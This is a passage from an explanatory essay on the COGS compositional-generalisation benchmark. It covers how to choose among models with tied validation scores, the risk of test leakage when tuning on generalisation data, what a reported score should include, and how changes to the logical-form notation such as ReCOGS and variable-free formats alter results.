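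An inverse correlation can arise when a feature helps on one distribution and misleads on the other, such as a background that appears with one kind of object in training and another in the test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce one. Neither explanation fits COGS well, because its training formulas come from fixed rules and learning rule B brings no advantage on the validation set. COGS models with the same validation score have very different generalisation scores, a pattern that Teney and colleagues treat as a sign of underspecification rather than a trade-off.

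The line may reflect researchers' choice of tests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a misleading feature, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks do not test what they are supposed to. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger of relying on such a feature with a network trained to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a network that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients.

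A high correlation can also hide failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of the subsets made up more than half of the shifted test data. Such a search favours subsets that break the pattern, so it is less surprising that they exist than that they are so large and their examples have something recognisable in common.

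*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data that combine several sources, where the frequency of each label within each source changes after training. It also reports no strong correlation, across five seeds, between a model's accuracy on its worst group before and after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor. Five runs could easily miss a moderate correlation, but they are evidence against one as strong as those in Miller and colleagues' table.

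These findings are compatible with the original ones. Miller and colleagues said that not all shifts produce a line, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues accept that many benchmarks do. They disagree about how reassuring this is. The line is good news for someone whose future data will differ from the training data only as one photograph collection differs from another, but it offers little reassurance to someone who expects new combinations or misleading cues.

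### When validation remains useful

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the original distribution and *b* its accuracy on the shifted one. Miller and colleagues say that a group of models has the correlation property if a single increasing function *t* satisfies |*t*(*a*) − *b*| ≤ ε for every model in the group. The function *t* predicts shifted accuracy from original accuracy, and ε is the largest error allowed.

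A model is therefore certain to be better than another on the shifted data if its predicted accuracy is more than 2ε higher. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ε is about one percentage point for some of their image datasets, so a predicted lead of more than two points would be enough there. The validation set must also be large enough to measure *a* accurately, and the models must differ in *a* by more than the sampling error.

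Validation scores alone cannot establish that the property holds, because it concerns accuracy on data that the validation set does not contain. At least a few models have to be scored on shifted examples. Miller and colleagues suggest that if models' accuracies fall on a line for one shift, they are likely to do so for similar shifts. This is reasonable for another batch of photographs but would need checking for a new kind of sentence.

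For COGS, ε has to be large. The three embedding schemes had the same validation accuracy, so any function *t* must predict the same generalisation accuracy for all of them. Their actual scores ranged from 62% to 80%, and even the best single prediction, 71%, is nine points off for the lowest and highest. A lead in predicted accuracy would therefore have to exceed 18 points to be reliable, but models that all score 100% on validation have the same predicted accuracy. Perhaps their true error rates on ordinary sentences differ in the third decimal place and follow their generalisation scores, but 3,000 sentences are too few to detect this.

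The COGS validation set can still show that a model, such as the early-stopped Transformer, has not finished learning the ordinary sentences. Once several models reach 100%, choosing between them requires other evidence.

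## Choosing a model when validation scores are all perfect

When every candidate model scores 100% on the validation set, researchers can fix the training procedure in advance and skip model selection, or they can use other evidence to choose a model. They have tried samples of the generalisation set, other benchmarks, measurements of the trained network, and a handful of examples from the target distribution.

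### A fixed training budget

With a fixed budget, a researcher sets the number of training steps beforehand, trains the model with several random seeds and reports the average score of the final checkpoints. Keysers and colleagues did this for CFQ, with five runs per experiment, so that differences in training length could not affect the comparison. Csordás and colleagues did the same on COGS, training each model for 50,000 steps.

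The training budget has to be long enough, but the validation set gives no way to tell how long that is. Published budgets for COGS range from 6,000 to 70,000 steps. A long budget is safer on COGS but takes more computing time.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of *s* across seeds, and each method gets *n* seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). For a five-point difference to equal two standard errors, each method needs 12 seeds if *s* is 6 points, as it was for Kim and Linzen's Transformer, and 116 if *s* is 19 points, as it was when Kim retrained that model. Long training also reduces the number of seeds needed, because it made the best Transformers' scores almost identical across seeds.

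Even with a fixed budget, the other settings still have to be chosen. If someone used only the validation set to choose among Csordás and colleagues' three embedding schemes, they would in effect be picking at random, and could expect the average of the three schemes' generalisation scores, about 73%.

Researchers can choose some settings by reasoning about the task. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) reports that all its versions of one grammar-based parser scored at least 99.9% on the validation set. That parser ignores words that occur too rarely in training, and the usual threshold was seven occurrences. The researchers lowered it to one for COGS, because the lexical cases depend on words that occur only once. They needed no generalisation examples to decide this, but they needed to know how the test was built.

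### Validating on generalisation examples

Csordás and colleagues called for a separate validation set for generalisation. They suggested making the final test harder than this set, so that a model tuned too closely to the validation examples would do badly on the test. This is easy to arrange for nesting depth. In COGS, for example, validation could use sentences with three or four nested phrases, and the test could use deeper ones.

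An easier version of the modifier case is less obvious. It would be useful only if progress on it carried over to the harder case. Sentences with modified indirect objects are one candidate, but Kumon and Yanaka's models did far better on those than on sentences with modified subjects.

Since COGS has no such validation set, Conklin and colleagues made one for their meta-learning experiments. They drew a small sample from the generalisation set and called it "Gen Dev". They never trained on it, but used it to choose two settings of their method: the size of the trial update, and how strongly to favour similar examples when picking the second batch. They mostly took the settings of the underlying LSTM and Transformer from earlier work. They then retrained the models from scratch with new seeds and scored only the last checkpoint, at step 6,000. If they had kept the seeds that did best on the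 sample, their results would have partly reflected luck.

The five Transformers ranked in the same order on the sample as on the full generalisation set. The plain Transformer averaged 54.7% on the sample and 58.6% on the full set, while the best meta-learning version averaged 64.1% and 66.7%. Some of this agreement may be luck, since three of the five were within half a point of each other on the full set.

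Other researchers adopted the protocol. *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021) reports tuning on such a sample and rerunning the best settings with five seeds. *LAGr* (2022), which introduced a parser that produces graphs instead of strings, used a sample of 1,000 generalisation examples. The researchers tried four learning rates, three batch sizes, two dropout rates and two embedding sizes, and for Transformers also two depths and two numbers of attention heads. The full Transformer grid has 192 combinations, or 960 training runs with the five seeds they used for each configuration. They trained every model for 70,000 steps, then retrained the best configurations with at least ten seeds.

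A sample of 1,000 would easily separate an embedding scheme that scores 62% from one that scores 80%, since the standard error at 60% accuracy is about 1.5 points. However, it contains only about 48 examples of each case and is weighted towards lexical cases, as the full set is. A setting that adds four points to accuracy on the lexical cases raises the overall score by 3.4 points, while one that adds 20 points on the structural cases raises it by 2.9. Selecting by overall score will therefore tend to favour the better lexical learner.

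### Does this leak the test?

Conklin and colleagues themselves wrote that a parser should in principle know nothing about the generalisation set during training. Tuning on a sample of that set weakens this condition, even if the model never trains on the sample, because the chosen settings depend on the kinds of novelty in the test. Retraining with new random seeds does not remove this dependence. Discarding the sampled sentences before the final test would not remove it either, because the remaining sentences have the same 21 kinds of novelty.

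Keysers and colleagues chose their settings on CFQ using only in-distribution data. This keeps the test data from influencing the choice, but when validation scores are tied, it amounts to choosing at random. The published score may then depend more on the luck of that choice than on the architecture.

Researchers in domain generalisation, where a model trains on data from several sources and faces a new one, had already argued about this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, held that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compared three rules:

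| Selection rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Validate on held-out examples from the training sources | The new source resembles the old ones |
| Leave out each training source in turn and validate on it | The new source differs from the old ones as they differ from each other |
| Validate on the test source ("oracle" selection) | The researcher has labelled examples from the test source |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, but they accepted it for studying incomplete methods if researchers label the results and limit their access to the test source. They limited themselves to 20 queries per method, one for each choice of settings, with no early stopping. They also found that careful ordinary training beat the best earlier average on all four image collections in their main comparison. Similarly, an ordinary Transformer later caught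 up with specialised methods on COGS.

The rule for choosing a model can determine whether a method seems to work at all. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites a finding on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours. Most of the gains from specialised methods vanished once researchers stopped using the test data to choose models.

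*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) gives a way to estimate the possible leak: subtract the test accuracy under in-distribution selection from the accuracy under oracle selection. For the three embedding schemes on COGS, this gives 80% − 73% = 7 points. The same paper recommends testing on several new sources at once, because it is harder to tune a model to all of them than to one. The 21 cases in COGS offer some protection, but 18 are lexical, and a single change can improve most of those together.

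Leaving out one source at a time could also be adapted to COGS. A researcher could tune on some of the generalisation cases and test on the rest, as long as near-duplicates, such as the versions of a case for names and for common nouns, stay on the same side of the split. Tuning on lexical cases would probably not help with structural ones, though, since longer training greatly improved accuracy on lexical cases but left it near zero on structural ones.

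Another option, which uses no generalisation examples, is to make new gaps in the training data, for instance by removing every sentence in which "cat" is an object, and to validate on the removed sentences. These gaps still have to resemble those in the test, so the researcher must know or guess what kind of novelty to expect. The closest evidence comes from image recognition, where Camposampiero and colleagues found that selection criteria designed for unseen combinations of attributes were no better than ordinary validation.

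Tuning on generalisation data is a reasonable way to find out how well a Transformer *can* do on COGS, but it cannot show how well the same Transformer would have done if nobody had known what the test contained.

### Tuning on another benchmark

Csordás and colleagues suggested that when an easier validation set is hard to build, researchers could use several datasets with the same generalisation problem, some for development and others for testing. This avoids the leak, as long as what works on one dataset also works on the others.

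Their own embedding experiments give a small test of using PCFG results to choose a scheme for COGS. Position embedding downscaling was the best scheme on both datasets, by about two points each time, so tuning on PCFG would have picked the right one. But the other two schemes ranked in opposite orders on the two datasets, and someone choosing between them on PCFG would have picked the one that scored 16 points lower on COGS.

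Sun, Williams and Hupkes tested the assumption on a larger scale in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023). They trained six kinds of model on four datasets: COGS, SCAN, and two collections of human-written database questions called GeoQuery and Spider. The models were two LSTMs, a Transformer, a parser designed for compositionality, and T5 and BART, two Transformers already trained on large amounts of text. The datasets had 18 train-test splits in total, most of them compositional and some random.

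For each pair of splits, they used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly the two splits ranked the models. τ is the share of model pairs that both splits put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Comparison | Average τ | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A split with itself, using different seeds | 0.76 | 88% |
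| COGS with the other datasets | 0.36 | 68% |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 | 61% |

COGS predicted results on other datasets better than any other dataset did, but a researcher who relied on it would still put nearly one pair of models in three in the wrong order. Guessing would get half the pairs wrong. Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached a τ of 0.7, and none of those ten involved COGS.

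Datasets can rank models differently even when they test the same type of generalisation. Sun and colleagues made a version of COGS that tests longer examples and compared it with the length splits of other datasets. The rank correlation (τ) was 0.54 with GeoQuery and 0.01 with SCAN. Choosing between the Transformer and the one-directional LSTM by their scores on SCAN's length split would have favoured the LSTM (15% against 0%), but the Transformer did better on the standard COGS generalisation set (56% against 21%).

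Many of the closest matches were between a random split and a compositional one. For example, GeoQuery's random split and one of Spider's compositional splits ranked the models similarly, with a τ of 0.84. Scores on that random split ranged from 74% to 93%, which was wide enough to distinguish the models, unlike the range on the COGS validation set.

The study covers only six models, and they differ from one another far more than versions of one model trained at different learning rates would. A good learning rate or training length might therefore still carry over between benchmarks. But the study does show that tuning on one dataset for another is not justified merely because both are called tests of compositional generalisation.

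### Measurements of the trained network

Researchers could choose a model without out-of-distribution data if some property of the network itself indicated how well it would generalise. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for such a property using COGS and two other datasets. They reasoned that a model that builds meanings phrase by phrase should represent "the cake on the plate" in much the same way regardless of the surrounding words.

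An encoder's tree score is based on how much the context of a phrase changes its representation. The encoder processes the sentence normally, then again with the words of the phrase prevented from drawing on words outside it. The distance between the two representations measures the effect of the context. These distances are used to find the division of the sentence into nested phrases that the context affects least. The tree score is high if the context affects this division much less than it affects random ones.

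On two of the three datasets, the tree score correlated better with compositional generalisation than in-distribution accuracy did. This is easy to achieve when in-distribution accuracy is nearly constant. Even with a correlation, the model with the highest tree score may not generalise best, or even well.

In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) examined the difference between a signal that correlates with generalisation and one that helps select a model. They used simple networks that output a single number, and data from biology rather than language, so the results bear on COGS only by analogy. For each task they ran 20 or 30 replications, each with a new pool of 48 networks that differed in learning rate, width, depth and regularisation. They trained every network for 100 passes.

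Rank transfer is the rank correlation between networks' losses on validation data and their losses on shifted data. It is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the order on validation data doesn't predict the order on shifted data. It was 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks, and 0.19 on predicting how cells respond to unseen drugs. On tasks that involved predicting molecular properties, it was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the test molecules had unfamiliar core structures. A shift can thus make a task harder without changing which model is best, and in that case ordinary validation still works.

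They then tried choosing networks by two measurements that use only training data. One was curvature, meaning how sharply the training loss bends in the steepest direction as the weights change. Many researchers expect networks in flatter regions to generalise better. The other took less compute and was based on the average size of the activations, the numbers that the network's units pass on. The table compares the networks each rule picked, after networks that had largely stopped working were removed.

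| Task | Rank transfer | Performance measure | Validation loss | Activation size | Curvature | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility of unfamiliar molecules | 0.72 | Error (lower is better) | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Drug response | 0.19 | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.480 |
| Amylase, a protein | 0.01 | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.011 | −0.010 | −0.062 | −0.015 |
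| Hydrophobic core of proteins | −0.10 | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.312 |

Activation size did as well as validation on the molecular task, where validation already worked, but neither activation size nor curvature helped on the proteins. Nagarsekar and colleagues had expected these measurements to become more useful as validation became less so. On the hydrophobic core task, choosing by curvature did worse than choosing at random. Better networks were available for that task, since the best in the pool had a squared error of 20.6 and the one selected using validation had 22.9.

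Combining validation loss with activation size gave mixed results. Before the defective networks were removed, the combination significantly improved results in three of the four main comparisons but significantly worsened them on the hydrophobic core task, where selection by validation loss most needed improvement. After the defective networks were removed, the worsening on the hydrophobic core task was still significant, but only one of the three improvements was.

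On most tasks, activation size did correlate with the generalisation gap, which is the loss on shifted data minus the loss on training data. But the gap is the wrong quantity to minimise. Suppose one network has a training loss of 1 and a gap of 4, and another has a training loss of 5 and a gap of 1. The second has the smaller gap, but its loss on shifted data is 6, compared with 5 for the first.

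Small activations can also be a sign that a network has failed. On the amylase task, selecting networks by activation size at first seemed to work better than selecting by validation performance in all 20 replications. But in most of the selected networks, nearly every unit output zero, so they gave almost the same prediction for every protein. Predicting the average happened to produce a low squared error on this task, but it is useless for telling good variants from bad ones. The advantage disappeared once Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded networks with more than half their units inactive.

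On COGS, the validation accuracies are tied, so their rank correlation with the generalisation scores is undefined. A researcher could break the ties with validation loss, but stopping on that criterion ended Kim and Linzen's training runs too soon. Any internal measurement proposed as a replacement, including the tree score, needs a direct test of whether the model it picks generalises better than one chosen at random.

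### A few examples from the target distribution

Researchers sometimes have a little data from the new distribution, but not enough to train on. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) uses as few as five unlabelled examples of this data to choose a training checkpoint. The method feeds the examples to successive checkpoints and summarises the activations in all layers. These summaries form a path that shows how the network's response to the new data changes during training. Data from the training distribution gives a second path. Training continues to help while the two paths move in compatible directions, so the method chooses the checkpoint at which they begin to move in opposite directions.

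The method beat established alternatives on image tasks, including choosing checkpoints from networks trained on ImageNet and then applied to photographs of food, plants and animals. It has not been shown to work for semantic parsing, and it may not suit COGS. Guiroy and colleagues assume that performance on the new data typically improves up to a point and then declines, and they look for that turning point while performance on the original task is still improving. On COGS, the generalisation score keeps rising long after the validation score has levelled off, so the danger is stopping training too soon.

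Choosing a model is much easier with labelled examples from the target distribution. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) concerns methods that choose which target examples to label, to find the best of several models with few labels. According to the paper, these labels are worth collecting because validation data from another distribution cannot in general identify the best model reliably.

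When models differ as much as they do on COGS, even a small random sample of labelled examples is enough to tell them apart. Separating a model with 62% accuracy from one with 80% by two standard errors takes about 50 sentences. Labelling that many takes little work, but because so few are needed, a researcher who has looked briefly at the generalisation set can have a large advantage over one who has not.

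### What a COGS result should report

Published COGS scores come from quite different procedures. *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* (2021) is one of the papers that kept the original early-stopping approach after other researchers had begun to avoid it.

| Work | When training ended | Data that guided the choice of checkpoint or settings |
|---|---|---|
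| Kim and Linzen | After five checks without lower validation loss | Ordinary validation set |
| *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* | After five checks without higher validation accuracy, or at 30,000 steps | Ordinary validation set |
| Conklin and colleagues | At 6,000 steps | Sample of the generalisation set |
| *LAGr* | At 70,000 steps | 1,000 generalisation examples |
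| Csordás and colleagues | At 50,000 steps | Generalisation set, for the embedding scheme |

A ten-point difference between two of these works could come from the models, the length of training or the data used for tuning. To make a score interpretable, researchers need to report how long they trained, which checkpoint they scored, which settings they tried and how they chose among them. When the candidates' validation scores are tied, their average generalisation score is more informative than the best one alone.

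Researchers also need to report the number of seeds and the average and spread of the scores, and to use the same seeds for every method they compare. If they used some seeds for tuning, they should use others for the final score.

Scores for each of the 21 cases are essential, because models with similar overall scores can have different abilities. Conklin and colleagues found that two versions of their method with nearly the same overall score did well on different cases. Per-case scores also show whether tuning improved the structural cases or only the lexical ones.

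Finally, researchers should report any use of generalisation data alongside the score, including informal use such as watching the generalisation curve while deciding how long to train. They should say how many examples they used, for which decisions, and how many configurations they compared on them. A baseline needs the same access to this data and the same tuning effort as the new method, or the comparison will favour whichever model was tuned on it.

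## How the format of the logical form changes the score

Kim and Linzen describe COGS as a task that "approximates meaning interpretation in English", but its scoring rule compares strings. Many formulas can express the same meaning, and they had to choose one notation. A model may therefore fail because of the notation, even if it could have worked out the meaning.

Wu and colleagues tested how much such details matter. In three experiments, they changed the formulas or the training examples in ways that should make little difference to a model that interprets sentences. They trained a small Transformer and an LSTM from scratch, with 20 random seeds for each version. On the original COGS, both models got almost none of the structural examples right.

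### Redundant symbols and skewed frequencies

A COGS variable such as `x_3` consists of three tokens, and only the number distinguishes it from other variables. In the first experiment, Wu and colleagues deleted "x" and "_" from every formula, so that `boy(x_3)` became `boy(3)`. They also deleted the parentheses in a second version, and both the parentheses and the commas in a third.

| Symbols removed | Transformer: isolated name to object | Transformer: name from subject to object | Transformer: overall | LSTM: isolated name to subject | LSTM: overall |
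|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 74.4% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 32.1% |
| "x" and "_" | 81.1% | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.5% | 34.9% |
| Parentheses as well | 71.2% | 86.0% | 82.8% | 88.1% | 39.6% |
| Commas as well | 73.4% | 88.3% | 83.4% | 65.4% | 36.5% |

The Transformer's score on isolated names as objects rose by almost 19 points, although the new formulas mean exactly the same as the old ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is how often certain pairs of tokens occur. In `help.theme(x_2, Paula)`, the name follows a comma. In the training formulas, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, follows one only 4,279 times and "Paula" never does. A model that has just written a comma is therefore very likely to write "x". When the format no longer includes "x", the alternatives to a name are many separate numbers, each less frequent than "x" was.

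This may also help explain why Kim and Linzen found names harder than common nouns. A common noun's variable begins with the "x" that the model already predicts after the comma, but for a name the model has to produce a different token.

Token frequencies cannot be the whole explanation, because "Paula" also follows a comma when it is a subject, and in that case the Transformer scored 97.6% with the original notation. The new notation also shortens the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" from 40 tokens to 28, which could make it easier to write without a mistake. But deleting the parentheses shortens it to 20 tokens and did not improve the Transformer's score any further. None of the deletions significantly improved scores on the structural cases.

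### Index numbers that never occur in training

The second experiment concerned the depth cases. Because variable numbers are word positions, deeply nested sentences need higher numbers than any in the training set. Each number is a separate token whose embedding starts out random, with no built-in relation between 47 and 48, so the network cannot learn to use a number that never occurs in training. The Transformer that Wu and colleagues trained also learns a separate embedding for each position in a sequence, so it has the same problem with positions beyond the longest training example.

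To provide practice with high variable numbers, they joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables. If the first sentence has six tokens, `cat(x_1)` in the next sentence becomes `cat(x_7)`. They added as many as 3,072 of these longer examples. Joining sentences does not deepen the nesting, because each sentence still has at most two levels.

Both models improved greatly on the depth cases and scored far above the best published Transformer results, which the paper lists as 25% on sentential complements and 35% on PP nesting. Wu and colleagues conclude that the near-total failure on nested clauses was largely due to the lack of long training sequences.

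The experiment doesn't show which aspect of length mattered, because the joined examples give the model practice with high index numbers, late positions and long outputs all at once. Practice with long outputs could be important, since most of the depth errors that Kim and Linzen examined were outputs that ended too early. Late positions are probably not the only cause. T5, a pretrained Transformer that uses the distances between tokens instead of absolute positions, still scored 0% on deeper complements and 9% on deeper PP nesting with the original data.

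In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) tested the same type of Transformer on a revised version of COGS that includes the longer examples. Its score rose from 0.4% to 52% on deeper complements and from 8.4% to 40% on deeper PP nesting, but it still got about half of the deeper sentences wrong.

### Position numbers tied to the object role

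Length cannot explain why models fail on modified subjects, so Wu and colleagues suspected that the variable numbers were again the cause. In the training data, modified nouns always come after the verb. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is `x_3`, and a modified noun can hardly have a lower number. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is `x_1`. The correct formula therefore contains `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)`, which links a modifier to a number that no modified noun has in training.

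The order of the terms causes a similar problem. In the correct formula, this modifier term comes right after the last semicolon, before the term for the burning. No training formula has a modifier there, and Wu and colleagues found that the models never put one there. Whenever a model wrote a modifier term, its first variable was a number that had appeared in that position during training.

In the third experiment they broke this link between modifiers and high numbers without putting a PP modifier on any subject. In 5% of the training examples with a prepositional phrase, they moved the object to the front, a change called preposing. "Noah ate the cake on the plate", for instance, would become "The cake on the plate Noah ate", with this logical form:

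`*cake(x_1); *plate(x_4); cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4) AND eat.agent(x_6, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_6, x_1)`

The cake is still the thing eaten, but its number is now 1 instead of 3, and its modifier term comes directly after the last semicolon. Another version also has one to three "um"s in some sentences, which shift the numbers of the words that follow.

Preposing raised the Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 18.6%, and the filler words raised it to 20.5%. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 0% to 8.1% and then to 8.7%. The position numbers were therefore one reason for the complete failure, but the Transformer still got almost 80% of these sentences wrong and the LSTM more than 90%. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the numbering, but that stronger conclusion depends on a further experiment in which participial phrases modify subjects during training.

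Many of the remaining errors are mistakes about meaning and would be wrong in any notation. Bruns tested ten Transformers on the revised data and looked at simple sentences where the agent comes before the verb and the output has a single wrong term. In 740 of these 767 errors, the models gave the agent role to the noun nearest the verb, as if "The girl in the house sneezed" meant that the house sneezed.

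### ReCOGS and semantic exact match

Wu and colleagues used these results to build ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS. The training set grows from 24,155 to 135,547 examples and includes joined sentences, preposed objects and filler words. The formulas drop "x" and "_" and put all nouns at the front. Names get index numbers too, so `Mia(4)` and `Mia(5)` can be two people called Mia. Verbs and roles become separate terms, so `eat.agent(6, 7)` turns into `eat(6) AND agent(6, 7)`.

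The most important change is that the index numbers are random, so they no longer indicate a word's position in the sentence. Every training example appears in five versions with different numbers. A model cannot predict which numbers the reference formula will use, so it can only output its own and use them consistently.

Exact match would reject almost all correct answers under this scheme, so Wu and colleagues introduced semantic exact match. It counts a prediction as correct if its variables can be renamed, one-to-one, to those in the reference so that the two formulas contain the same set of terms. The order of the terms does not matter.

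For example, suppose the reference for "A cat saw a dog" is:

`cat(12); dog(7); see(30) AND agent(30, 12) AND theme(30, 7)`

and a model writes:

`dog(4); cat(9); see(2) AND theme(2, 4) AND agent(2, 9)`

The strings differ in nearly every position, so exact match gives no credit. But replacing 9 with 12, 4 with 7 and 2 with 30 turns the model's terms into `dog(7)`, `cat(12)`, `see(30)`, `theme(30, 7)` and `agent(30, 12)`. These are the same terms as in the reference, so semantic exact match accepts the answer. If the model had written `agent(2, 4)` and `theme(2, 9)`, the same replacements would make the dog the one that sees. No other mapping would fit the nouns, so the answer would count as wrong.

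The scoring rule alone can change a result considerably. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2023), in *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations*, tested a model that first predicts which output tokens each word contributes and then puts them in order. On modified subjects in COGS, the model averaged 9% by exact match and 33% when the order of terms was ignored. It chose the right tokens for 50% of these sentences. Roughly 24 of those 50 points came from sentences where the order differed from the reference without changing the meaning, and another 17 from sentences where the order did change the meaning. These averages are rough because results varied widely over the ten seeds. On the other COGS cases, the scoring rule changed the score by at most six points.

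Both of Wu and colleagues' models scored near 100% on in-distribution test sentences in ReCOGS, as models do in COGS. You therefore cannot tell from in-distribution accuracy that the notation affects generalisation.

ReCOGS is harder than COGS overall, although the models no longer score zero on any case. On modified subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Wu and colleagues also made a variant called ReCOGS_pos, which keeps the position numbers, and both models did much better on it. Bruns puts the Transformer at 88.6% overall and 19.7% on modified subjects. The original numbering therefore made COGS easier in one respect, even though it made it harder in others. A model can read a noun's position number off its place in the sentence whenever it needs it, whereas with random numbers it has to keep track of which number it gave to each thing.

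### The variable-free format

Other researchers removed the variables altogether. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, wanted to learn a grammar that builds a sentence and its formula in parallel, and grammars of that kind cannot handle logical variables. They therefore converted the COGS formulas into nested expressions, so that "A zebra needed to walk" becomes `need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra))`. The table shows how each format identifies the animal with the need and the one that would walk:

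| Format | The zebra | The one with the need | The one that would walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | `zebra(x_1)` | `need.agent(x_2, x_1)` | `walk.agent(x_4, x_1)` |
| ReCOGS | `zebra(8)` | `need(31) AND agent(31, 8)` | `walk(19) AND agent(19, 8)` |
| Variable-free | no separate term | `need(agent = zebra, …)` | `walk(agent = zebra)` |

T5 scored 89.8% on the variable-free version without extra training data. To reach that score, it must have got at least 29% of the structural examples right, even if it got every lexical example right (7 × 0.898 − 6 ≈ 0.29). On the original format, Yao and Koller report 83% overall for T5, with an average of 3% on the structural cases. The two teams trained T5 differently, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

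Wu and colleagues object that the variable-free format loses meaning. In the COGS formula, the repeated `x_1` ensures that the zebra with the need is the one that would walk. The variable-free formula has "a zebra" in two places with nothing linking them, so on an ordinary reading it means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk. If one zebra needs another to walk, but no zebra needs to do the walking itself, the variable-free formula is true and the original sentence is false. For the same reason, the format cannot express "A zebra saw itself" or "Every zebra ate its meal".

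Qiu and colleagues describe their conversion as "deterministic and reversible". Both sides can be right, because the COGS generator leaves out sentences that repeat a noun, such as "A zebra needed a zebra to walk". A second `zebra` in a formula must therefore refer to the same zebra as the first, so the original formula can be recovered. Recovery depends on this restriction on the dataset, since the formula alone doesn't specify which zebra is meant. The format also makes the task easier, because the model can copy a word instead of keeping a variable consistent. Wu and colleagues accept that some other notation without variables could capture these meanings.

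The simpler format does not always help with new structures. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues pretrained Transformers with up to 374 million weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on both formats. Adding layers stopped helping after two to four layers on the variable-free version and after four to six on the original. Because the sentences express the same phenomena in both versions, Petty and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the output. Even the largest models consistently failed on the structural cases in both formats, although the researchers ran each condition only once for this comparison.

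*Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) still uses this format, where the formula for "A girl in a house sneezed" is `sneeze(agent = girl(nmod.in = house))`. The modifier sits inside the brackets of its noun, just as the phrase sits inside the sentence, and no position number ties it to the object role. Scores on these formulas are not comparable with scores on the original COGS.

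### Syntax trees instead of logical forms

If the notation were the only obstacle, models should succeed when the output has no variables or roles. Yao and Koller tested this before ReCOGS appeared. The grammar that generated COGS is unambiguous, so each sentence has a unique syntax tree, and they could replace the logical forms with these trees. They also replaced the grammar's very specific symbols with plain ones such as "NP". In another version, the output was a part-of-speech tag for each word, such as "N" for a noun. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, another pretrained Transformer, on all three tasks.

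| Output | Model | Modified subjects | Deeper sentential complements | Deeper PP nesting | Lexical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | BART | 0% | 0% | 12% | 91% |
| Logical form | T5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 97% |
| Syntax tree | BART | 0% | 9% | 22% | 99% |
| Syntax tree | T5 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 99% |
| Part-of-speech tags | BART | 0% | 6% | 19% | 98% |
| Part-of-speech tags | T5 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 98% |

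The models still failed on new structures, although parsers with built-in knowledge of structure did well. The tagging results are the most striking, because a simple program that gives each word its most frequent training tag scores 92% on modified subjects. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produced eleven tags for nine words and tagged "on" as a verb. In training, a verb always follows a subject noun, and T5 followed that pattern even though "on" is never a verb.

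These results show that redundant symbols and variable numbers cannot be the only causes of structural failure, but they don't refute Wu and colleagues. The trees and tag sequences in the depth cases are still longer than those in training, and Yao and Koller did not add joined or preposed sentences. The tagging error also shows that a model can learn a link between position and role without any numbers in the output. The two sets of results are consistent on modified subjects. Unfamiliar numbers kept the score at zero, but most of the difficulty remained after Wu and colleagues made the numbers familiar.

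Yao and Koller also had models answer questions in English about COGS sentences. T5 did well on the structural cases, but every model struggled with a harder version that required resolving structural ambiguities. The answer format can therefore change the score a lot, and an easy format may not require the model to work out the sentence's structure.

### Checking equivalence with a theorem prover

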